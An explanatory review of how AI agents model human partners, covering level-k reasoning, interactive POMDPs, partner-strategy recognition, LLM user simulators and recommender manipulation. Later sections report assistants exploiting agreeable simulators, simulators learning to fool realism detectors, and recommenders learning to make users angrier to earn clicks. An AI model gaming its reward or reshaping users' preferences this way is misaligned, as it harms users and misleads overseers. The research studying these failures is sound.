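Two level-1 players fail because both fetch the extinguisher, while a level-1 player and a level-2 player succeed together. Thinking further ahead does not help by itself. A level-3 agent fails with a level-1 person because it overestimates how far ahead the person thinks.

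Cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (2023) explains the usual version, in which a player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, where m is the average level:

```
share of players at level j  =  e^(−m) · m^j / j!
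```

A level-2 player assumes that partners are either level-0 or level-1, in the ratio 1 to m. If m is 1.5, the player thinks 60% of partners are level-1 and will take the extinguisher, so the player takes the hydrant, as in the level-k model. If m is 0.8, the player thinks 56% are level-0 and will take the hydrant, so the player takes the extinguisher.

Both models were built to predict choices, mostly in short games. An agent that interacts with someone for longer has to update its view of them as it goes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent can't see the full state. It keeps a belief, which gives each possible state a probability, and revises this belief after every observation. Their interactive POMDP adds a model of the partner to the state:

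```
level 0:  state = s
level ℓ:  state = (s, model of the partner at level ℓ − 1)
```

The partner model can include the partner's goals, abilities and beliefs. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about what the partner believes about the world. A level-2 agent also has beliefs about what the partner believes about the agent. After each observation, the agent updates all these beliefs at once.

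Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi contrast this with an ordinary POMDP, where the partner can appear only as noise in a fixed transition function. In their example game, one door hides a prize that gains the player 10 points, and another hides a tiger that loses the player 100. Listening takes away 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After hearing two growls from the left, a player alone can be 97% sure the tiger is there, and opening the other door gains 6.7 points on average. If a second player opens a door on 20% of turns, which puts the tiger behind a random door again, a player who treats this as noise can be only 95% sure, and the average gain falls to 4.8 points. A player with a model of the partner could work out when they are likely to open a door, and learn over time whether they are hasty or patient.

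### Why depth is expensive

To predict a partner who plans, the agent has to solve the partner's planning problem. At the next level, that problem includes predicting the agent, who also plans. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite a result that with M possible models at each level and ℓ levels, solving one interactive POMDP is equivalent to solving on the order of M^ℓ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, there are about 10 problems at one level, 100 at two and 1,000 at three, and each is hard to solve. If the nesting never stops, a computer can approach the exact solution but can't reach it in finite time.

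Designers can save computation by simplifying the model of the partner. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the partner as if they could see the whole state, so the computation needed for prediction grows only in proportion to the depth of recursion. Çelikok and colleagues cut the recursion short by considering each side separately and assuming that it already has a good enough model of the other. They also point out that when the two sides see different things, a person may still overrule a sensible action because they don't know what the AI knows, so the AI may first have to spend time bringing the person's beliefs into line.

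### How many levels do people use?

People seem to use few levels of reasoning about each other's thoughts. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) summarises earlier studies of competitive games, in which people tended to reason about their opponent's goals and beliefs, and went a level further when the opponent did so too. Thinking about what the opponent thinks of you brought some benefit, but further levels brought less and less.

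Levels are hard to measure because different levels can produce the same action. In the fire example, levels 0 and 2 both take the hydrant. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) finds the same problem in many standard games, including one where players negotiate how to divide items.

In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) dealt with this by asking people what they expected others to do as well as what they would do themselves. Their 394 student participants played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who cooperate earn more than two who defect. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Before each game, participants picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting, and in the first and last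 games they also estimated which strategies others would pick. Someone who always defects might expect others to choose at random, which is level-1 reasoning, or expect them to defect as well, which is level-2.

A substantial fraction of participants fit level 1 or level 2. The study did not look for higher levels, so it can't show that people stop at level 2. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2. Participants were also more likely to be at level 2 in the last of the 25 games than in the first, so even a person's depth of reasoning changes with practice. It can also depend on the game, as *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, citing earlier research. An agent that measures someone's level in one task can't assume that it will hold in the next.

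### What people believe about an AI partner

Yu and colleagues tested whether one extra level helps in practice. They trained a clone on recorded human play and called it a behavioural level-0 model, because it pays no attention to what the partner wants. Their behavioural level-1 model represents a person who watches the AI and tries to guess its goal, on the assumption that the AI moves as the clone would:

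```
belief in goal g  ∝  prior belief in g × probability of the AI's moves so far,

if a typical person pursued g
```

This is the same inference that an assistant makes about a person, but here the person makes it about the AI.

The game took place on an 8 × 8 grid. Each player could reach one star and one triangle, and the pair earned points only if both ended at the same shape without colliding. They could see each other move but could not communicate. In a first experiment, 190 people played towards assigned goals. The clone predicted 79% of their moves in test data, compared with 45% for a model based on the assumption that people take the shortest path.

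The researchers then trained several AI agents and tested them with three kinds of simulated people. The table gives average team performance for two of these.

| AI agent | Simulated person ignores the AI's goal | Simulated person infers the AI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Trained with the clone | 0.63 | 0.66 |
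| Trained with the belief model | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The agent trained with the belief model did much better than the clone-trained agent with partners who tried to read its goal, but worse with partners who did not. Whether the belief model helps in practice therefore depends on whether real people try to read the agent's goal.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of the five agents. Teams with the belief-trained agent did significantly better than teams with any other agent (p < .0001 against the clone-trained agent). A separate experiment with 300 people in a simpler grid gave similar results. The two agents trained with artificial populations had only eight training partners each, compared with 96 for the original Fictitious Co-Play agent, so they might have done better with more partners.

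The result is harder to interpret because people were poor at guessing an AI's goal. When they watched agents that made no effort to be understood, they picked the right one of two goals only 55% to 60% of the time. In the simpler grid, the behavioural belief model matched people's guesses 58% of the time, while a version that assumed perfectly efficient movement matched them 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

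Part of the benefit may therefore come from the agent's clearer movements. During training, its simulated partner responded to signs of its goal, so it had a reason to give them. In one layout, the belief-trained agent first moved up, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people went there too. The self-play agent moved down, which could have meant either goal, and 5 of 13 people ended at the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference first, and the belief-trained agent had no clear advantage.

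Yu and colleagues also trained agents purely to be readable, by giving them a bonus for moves from which the belief model could infer their goal. People guessed these agents' goals significantly more often, and most often when the belief model was based on the clone.

A program can also reason in the other direction, from a person's movements to what they believe about the robot. Brooks and Szafir had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed point or chased them. Participants knew which kind of robot they faced. From their moves alone, a program identified the right kind 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It mostly confused the robot that stood still with the one that headed for a fixed point, and the random robot with the chasing one. So people's paths revealed whether they thought it was safe to pass close by, which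 may be what a robot most needs to know. But accounting for these beliefs did not clearly help the program predict where people were going.

### Recognising a partner's strategy during play

An agent may not need to know what people believe if it can recognise how they play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an *Overcooked* agent called TALENTS. The researchers recorded games between artificial agents with different habits, compressed each player's behaviour into a few numbers, as GAMMA does, and sorted the results into groups. They then trained one agent to play differently with each group.

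During a game, TALENTS gives every group a weight and updates it after each of the partner's actions:

```
step 1:  weight × (probability the group gave to the action)^η,
         then rescale so that the weights add up to 1
step 2:  (1 − α) × weight + α / number of groups
```

The number η sets how quickly the agent learns. The second step, called fixed share, keeps every weight above zero, which helps the agent adapt when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two groups, η = 1, and each action is four times as likely under the partner's current strategy as under the other. After 30 actions without fixed share, the odds against the other strategy are about 10¹⁸ to 1. If the partner then switches, the agent needs more than 30 further actions to favour the right group. With fixed share and α = 0.05, it needs three. In tests where the partner switched halfway through the game, a version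 without fixed share kept its initial estimate of the partner's strategy, and its score dropped.

The table shows average scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. The single best response trained with a whole population at once.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

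The order reversed in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither cook can make a soup alone. Li and colleagues suggest that agents prepared for many kinds of partners, including unhelpful ones, stick less reliably to the fixed role this kitchen requires. They did not test this explanation.

They also ran a study in three of the kitchens, including Forced Coordination, with data from 119 people. TALENTS scored significantly higher overall than both other agents, and people rated it as more trustworthy and smoother to work with than the single best response. The overall scores do not show whether its weakness in Forced Coordination also appeared with people.

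Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a separate specialist for each group of partners. They illustrate why with a small game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other guesses the number or passes. A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and passing scores 0. Every trained pair has its own code, so the guesser has to work out the partner's code over 16 rounds. A single agent trained with many partners tends to settle on one cautious way of playing instead, since guessing blindly loses half a point per round on average and passing loses nothing. The more partners it trained with, the further it fell behind an agent that chose among specialists.

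In *Overcooked*, their method groups partners by how well they play together:

```
similarity of pairs A and B  =  total score when A and B swap partners
                                ÷ total score when each pair stays together
```

Neural networks then predict the partner's next subgoal, such as fetching an onion. Each group has its own network, and another, general network is trained on all groups. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose network makes predictions closest to the general network's.

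With a full view of the kitchen, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven layouts, and with a limited view it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, its advantage grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75. A rival method also chose among specialists. It picked the same action as the partner's original teammate more often but scored lower on average, another case in which greater accuracy didn't bring better performance. Ni and colleagues tested only with artificial partners, so they don't show that the method works with people.

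Despite its name, this kind of theory of mind predicts only what the partner will do next and does not model nested beliefs, such as what the partner thinks of the agent. Like other agents that prepare for a known class of partner, both systems can only fall back on the closest group when someone plays in a way that resembles none of them. They can follow a partner who switches strategy, but they do not predict switches caused by the agent's own actions.

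### Predicting how people learn

To make that prediction, an agent needs a model of how people learn. Instance-based learning is a theory from cognitive science in which people remember past situations, what they chose and how it turned out. They judge an option by a weighted average of the outcomes they remember, with more weight on experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation. With the theory's standard settings, and leaving aside similarity and random noise, an outcome from the previous round counts about seven times as much as one from four rounds ago.

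Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez combined this theory with level-k reasoning in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025). In their task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, 90 times. Sometimes they save more people by going to the same room, and sometimes by splitting up. A level-1 agent learns only from its own choices and their results. A level-2 agent uses a simulated level-1 learner to predict its partner's choice, then picks the room that works best with that choice. In simulations, pairs with one agent of each level did best, especially when the rescuers had to split up.

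The advantage disappeared with people. The researchers recruited 240 participants and analysed data from 194. They hid the partner's choices, so that people would have little chance to reason above level 1. On a scale from the worst to the best possible result, teams with the level-2 agent scored 0.64 and teams with the level-1 agent 0.65. A partner that chose at random led to a score of 0.54, and an optimal one to 0.86.

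The likely reason is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. With standard settings, the learning model got at most 65% of their choices right (guessing would get half). When Seow and colleagues fitted five settings to each participant, this rose to 80%. In a follow-up simulation, the level-2 agent with fitted models did better in rounds that required splitting up. However, the researchers fitted the model to the same choices it had to predict, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The simulation also replayed people's recorded choices, so participants could not respond to what the improved agent did. An agent in real use would have to estimate the settings while working with the person. And 90 choices in one sitting give little idea of how someone changes over days or weeks.

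Even a rough model of learning lets an agent estimate what people learn from its behaviour. Suppose the doorway robot stopped for someone at their last meeting but blocked their way three meetings before that. By the weights above, the person will expect about an 88% chance that it will stop again. If the order were reversed, they would expect a 12% chance. The robot could therefore teach people to make room by occasionally blocking their way. This may help everyone get through the door faster, or it may only serve the robot, a problem discussed in a later section.

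## Can language models stand in for human users?

Some of the studies in the previous section had hundreds of paid participants play short games with an AI agent. Training a chat assistant through reinforcement learning takes far more interaction. Joseph Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 conversations for each training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Few developers can find enough people for that many conversations with a half-trained assistant. Many instead have a language model, called a user simulator, play the human side of the conversation.

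The simulator starts with a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. It writes a first message, the assistant replies, and the simulator uses the conversation so far to write the next message. This continues until the simulator outputs an end marker or the conversation reaches a limit, which Suh and colleagues set at five user messages. Another language model, or a program that checks whether the task is done, then scores the result. In training, the score becomes the assistant's reward.

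In *Overcooked*, the next state depends on the kitchen as well as on the partner. In a plain conversation, once the assistant has replied, it depends only on what the user writes:

```
next state = conversation so far + assistant's reply + user's next message

P(next state | conversation so far, reply)
    = π_H(user's next message | conversation so far, reply, goal)
```

The user's policy is the whole transition function, and a simulator that replaces the user takes over that role. The assistant can't see the user's goal and must infer it from the messages. Suh and colleagues point out that a role-playing language model tends to write predictable messages, which makes the transition function almost deterministic. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an assistant that has only dealt with the simulator may be unprepared for them.

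### Three ways to simulate a user

The most common method is prompted role-play, in which the developer instructs an ordinary chat model to act as a user with a certain goal. Suh and colleagues, using a prompt from earlier work, instructed the model to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes. This method needs no human data. But companies train chat models to be helpful and clear, and much of that behavior remains when the models play users.

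A developer can make the simulated users differ by giving them personas. One persona in the study is in a hurry, sends a few words at a time and complains about long answers. Another misspells about one word in five. The developer still has to know how real users differ and how common each type is.

The third method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. The model learns to write the user's side of a conversation, rather than the assistant's side as in normal chatbot training, so this is behavioural cloning applied to conversation. Suh and colleagues used 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models. A language model summarised what each person wanted, and the simulator learned to predict the person's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. Fine-tuning raised the typical probability the simulator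 gave to each token (a word or part of a word) from about 13% to 24%.

### One assistant, four training partners

To compare these methods, Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with four simulators, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The reward, the judges and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so the assistants differed only in their training partner. The first simulator used role-play for every message. The second began each conversation with a real person's opening message and used role-play for the rest. The third did the same but added random personas. The fourth was the fine-tuned model, which also began from real opening messages.

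The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant must write the last reply. Three language models not used in training checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The table also includes results from a separate study with people.

| Training partner | Requirements met | Win rate over untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over untrained assistant, people |
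|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with real opening messages and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two assistants answered each message side by side, and the conversation continued from the answer the participant picked as better, for at least five turns. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the role-play-trained one.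 An agent trained with a clone of human players had likewise done better with people in the 2019 *Overcooked* study.

Participants often described the winning assistant as more personal and more aware of context, but some found its responses too long when they wanted something short. They liked the role-play-trained assistant's complete drafts but often called them stiff and full of bullet points.

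The human study leaves some doubt about the cause because its only role-play simulator was the plain version, which also lacked real opening messages. On WildBench, adding those messages accounted for about a third of the gap between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator, so they may explain part of the gap in the human study too. Participants also did only writing tasks, where the training partner seems to matter most. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more requirements than the role-play-trained one in creative writing, but there was no clear difference in maths or coding. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots.

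Larger simulators helped only if they had been fine-tuned on human data. Newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, using role-play and personas, produced assistants that beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, not significantly different from the original 61.3%. Fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in real messages.

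Developers could easily have missed the difference, because many test an assistant with the same simulator that trained it. When tested with the plain role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When tested with a new simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations that neither assistant had encountered, they scored 73.0 and 82.8, respectively.

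### Customers who are too easy to help

A simulator can also distort tests of finished agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The simulated customer has instructions, such as to exchange a suitcase for a red one, and the agent can look up and change records within company rules. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators on the same tasks, always with the same agent.

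Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how users behave. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, the researchers take the simulator's average M and the human average H and calculate

```
similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)
```

OpenAI's GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a similarity of 7. The fifth score starts at 100 and falls as the agent's success rate with the simulator gets further from its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. The sixth score is calculated the same way from the ratings users give the agent in a survey.

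The table compares three groups of human participants with one another, then shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, and for UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
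| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** |

The index is a rough measure. It counts words and phrases, so it can count an ordinary remark as a reaction to an error. It also compares averages, which a simulator could match even if none of its individual conversations looked human. Rare and common behaviours count equally, so rates of 1% and 2% give the same similarity as rates of 20% and 40%. The human customers were also playing a role, so they may have cared less about the outcome than real customers would.

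The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode, didn't know which order it was and needed eight messages. GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the return and the refund method, and finished in three. When an agent opened the wrong booking, the person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another action. An agent tested only with simulated customers like these gets little practice at dealing with confusion or missing information.

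Newer models may be even easier to help. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google play the customer. Its success rate with human customers is 63.6%, the same as in the earlier study, even though its agent is GPT-5.5 and the earlier study used GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused the earlier human result, part of the gap between human and simulated customers comes from the stronger agent.

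Simulators also rated the agent more leniently than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. The automatic check in τ-bench covers only the final database, and people thought 70.6% of the conversations that failed it were successful. This makes 63.6% a doubtful estimate of how often customers got what they wanted. The problem matters less for the comparison between people and simulators, because the same check was used for both.

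Zhou and colleagues suggest continuing to use simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Why the same kind of simulator looked good and bad

The two studies' results on fine-tuning seem to conflict. Fine-tuning produced the best training partner in the first, but the four specialised simulators in the second scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most general-purpose models.

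These four models were trained to do different things. CoSER-8B, for instance, was trained to play characters from books, and only UserLM-8B closely resembled the simulator from the first study. Model size explains little, because a fine-tuned simulator with 7 billion parameters had also been a good training partner.

The tasks differed much more. A WildChat simulator learns from short summaries of what people wanted, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and give the right names and numbers at the right time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialised models' poor results to weak instruction-following. Suh and colleagues had warned that their own simulator would struggle with τ-bench's long instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, yet its score for reacting to errors was the third highest of the 31 simulators.

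In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested simulators from both studies side by side. They divided each of 2,000 WildChat goals into one to seven parts. They called a simulated conversation usable if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and passed as human with at least one of three automatic detectors. In the table, SFTUser-14B is the simulator from Suh and colleagues' study, and UserLM-2.0 is Gul and colleagues' new model.

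| User | Goal conveyed | Passed as human | Usable, one-part goals | Usable, seven-part goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, role-play | 79.7% | 10.2% | 35% | 0% |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 58.2% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 50% | 0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 56% | 1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 91% | 13% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 88% | 82% |

UserLM-8B and SFTUser-14B behaved similarly. Both did reasonably well with simple goals, but when a goal had seven parts, they conveyed less than half of what they were supposed to ask for. The role-playing model stayed closer to its instructions but rarely passed as human. HumanLM-Opinion, another of the four specialised simulators in the τ-bench study, failed both to follow its instructions and to pass as human.

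Real opening messages probably also helped the fine-tuned simulator in the first study. In real conversations, people convey about 56% of their goal in the first message. Suh and colleagues gave their simulator that message, so it only had to write the follow-ups. In the other two studies, the simulator had to write the first message too.

The studies also used different criteria. A simulator that scores higher on a similarity index does not necessarily train a better assistant, just as lower prediction loss does not necessarily mean lower decision loss. Omissions probably do more harm in testing than in training. If a simulated customer never mentions that the suitcase should be red, a good agent fails the task, while in training the same omission may only make the reward noisier.

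The results are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on users' messages teaches a model how people continue an ordinary chat, which makes the model useful for training assistants in that setting, but it doesn't make a small model able to follow a page of instructions. Neither of the first two studies both trained assistants with a range of simulators and scored those simulators on the index, so how well the index predicts a simulator's value in training is unknown.

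### How an assistant exploits a simulator's flaws

An assistant can learn behaviour that earns reward only because its simulated user is unrealistic. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes a bad edit to a document. A person would reject the edit, but an agreeable simulator accepts it and compliments the assistant. The simulator may also reveal the answer too early, since it needs access to the answer to give feedback. The assistant then gets no practice at finding its own mistakes or asking useful questions.

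They prove a limit on how far such flaws can separate performance in simulation from performance with real users:

```
|J_real − J_sim|  ≤  R_max × [ H·δ₀ + (H − 1)·δ₁ + ... + 1·δ_(H−1) ]
```

J_real and J_sim are the assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and H is the number of turns. δ is the simulator's error at each turn, measured by adding up the differences between the simulator's and a person's probabilities of sending each possible next message. These errors compound as they do for cloned drivers and cooks. If δ is the same at every turn, the bracket equals 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, though this is again a worst case.

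In one set of experiments, researchers trained a small assistant model to help with document editing and maths. Training it with an ordinary, uncalibrated role-playing simulator lowered its editing score, which measures how closely the final text matches a target, from 32.2 to 26.1 and made its answers much longer. In maths, however, training with the same kind of simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, so an uncalibrated simulator is not always harmful.

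The researchers then calibrated the simulator by fine-tuning it on example conversations and froze it before training the assistant. The editing score rose to 34.6 and maths accuracy to 91.5%. But the example conversations came from a larger language model, not from people, so the results show that a better-behaved simulator can help without showing that it became more human.

Freezing a simulator risks distribution shift. Suh and colleagues note that their simulator learned from conversations with older assistants, so a new assistant may steer it into unfamiliar situations during training and exploit its unrealistic replies.

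One remedy is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only a turn or two, so that errors have little time to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn to ask clarifying questions that pay off several turns later. Another remedy is to refit the simulator periodically on people's conversations with the improved assistant, which requires some of the human data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

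### Training the simulator creates the same problem

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make the simulator more realistic, but this requires an automatic measure of realism, which the simulator can exploit too.

Gul and colleagues rewarded a fine-tuned simulator both for conveying its goal and for fooling a detector trained to recognise simulated users. When the detector was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed as human in the final test. Training without any reward for sounding natural gave 42.0%, so rewarding realism with a flawed measure was worse than not rewarding it. Using a language model as the judge was also worse than giving no such reward, at 14.0% or 24.5%, depending on how the judge gave its verdict.

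Retraining the detector every 25 steps solved much of the problem. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced usable conversations in 46.2% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for people. Reinforcement learning had made the simulator more useful, but not clearly more human, since a conversation had to pass only one of three detectors to count as usable. The strictest detector, trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0, gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human, while the version before reinforcement learning had scored 25.3% with its own specialised detector. The score from a detector trained on all the simulators also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text, rated the new version as more human, at 59.2% compared with 50.7%.

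Other simulator projects face the same difficulty. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a judge model can't tell its reply from the real user's, and warns that the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. In *OdysSim* (2026), a detector for such tricks cut their detected rate from about 20–25% to almost zero. The simulator may have stopped using tricks, or it may have found some the detector missed.

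*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives the simulator even more influence. Its simulated user rates each of the assistant's replies in the first person, and the average rating becomes the assistant's reward. A simulator that is too easy to please would distort both the conversation and the reward.

Phan and colleagues tried to give their simulator, *MIMESIS*, a better basis for its reactions by training it partly on chats in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the answer. They also rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits found in these chats, such as keeping some requirements secret, changing the request or refusing to clarify it. Agents trained with *MIMESIS* averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The *MIMESIS*-trained agents did better with all nine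 test simulators, none of which had been used in training. This is encouraging, because tests with unfamiliar simulators agreed with people's choices in the study by Suh and colleagues. But all nine simulators were language models, which may share flaws.

### Less cooperative personas

Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler approach, prompting the model to be more difficult, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with a prompt, based on their own findings, that told it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%.

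*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaced the hand-written prompt with a program, found by automated search, that writes up to ten personas for each task. Simulated users with these personas talk to an agent. The program scores well if the users resemble people on 19 features of their messages and if, as a group, they cover the range of real behaviour. A language model then uses the best and worst conversations to rewrite the program. In the customer-service tasks, the human examples came from the study by Zhou and colleagues.

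The search produced much more specific instructions than "be impatient". For instance, some personas leave the order number out of their first message or answer only one question at a time. In a blind test, 16 participants judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

The researchers also tested whether these personas made better training partners. They fine-tuned two copies of an agent on equal amounts of data. One copy learned only from successful conversations with the standard simulator, while the other also learned from conversations with the new personas. Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents. The persona-trained agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. If each agent took part in about half the chats, this gap in completion could easily be chance. People reported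 unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the persona-trained agent and 18.6% of chats with the other, but chats with the persona-trained agent took slightly longer.

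## When does learning from people's reactions lead to manipulation?

An assistant that trains with a simulated user can learn tricks that work only because the simulator is unrealistic. Real people also have weaknesses that an agent can learn to exploit. If an agent's reward depends on what people click, how they rate it or what mood they are in, the agent can increase its reward by serving them better or by changing them, and training favours whichever increases it more.

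Suppose a news app shows a user one article a day and earns 1 point per click. At first, the user clicks on gardening articles 60% of the time and angry political articles 40% of the time. Gardening articles don't change the user's tastes. But after a single angry article, the chance that the user clicks on later angry articles rises to 90% and stays there.

| First day | Second day | Expected clicks |
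|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Gardening | Angry | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Angry | Gardening | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Angry | Angry | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

The best plan starts with the article the user wants less, and the app can find this plan without a human model. A model-free method such as Q-learning learns by trial and error that showing an angry article on the first day leads to 1.3 clicks in total, while showing a gardening article leads to 1.2. It only needs a record of what the app showed the day before. The user's taste is a hidden part of the environment, and the app learns to change it because doing so leads to more clicks.

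The advantage of showing angry articles depends on how much weight the app gives to later clicks. If the app multiplies second-day clicks by a discount factor γ, the angry plan scores higher only when γ is above two thirds. An app that counts only today's click will start with gardening. Over ten days without discounting, angry articles bring in 8.5 clicks and gardening articles 6. Clicks don't measure whether the user is glad about the change.

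### Recommenders that tamper with their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analysed this problem with causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. One path leads directly from a recommendation to a click. Another leads from the recommendation to the user's interests, and from those interests to later clicks. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward through the indirect path. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on interests. Without that effect, the news app would show gardening on both days, so the real app exploits user tampering.

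Researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its reward is calculated. The news app instead changes the user, and a click is still worth 1 point. Because the user is part of the environment, Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as interference with the transition function.

Several remedies for reward tampering assume that a person's true preferences don't affect what the agent observes next. That assumption fails for a recommender, which observes clicks that depend on those preferences. In principle, designers could instead estimate the user's interests at the start and reward the system for the clicks those interests would have produced. But if a user who started out interested in gardening later took up politics independently, the system would keep recommending gardening. To avoid this, designers would need a human model that predicts how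 interests develop without the recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender by Q-learning on five simulated users. It made 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. Users who saw articles from the opposing side became more attached to their own side, a simplified version of an effect researchers have found on social media.

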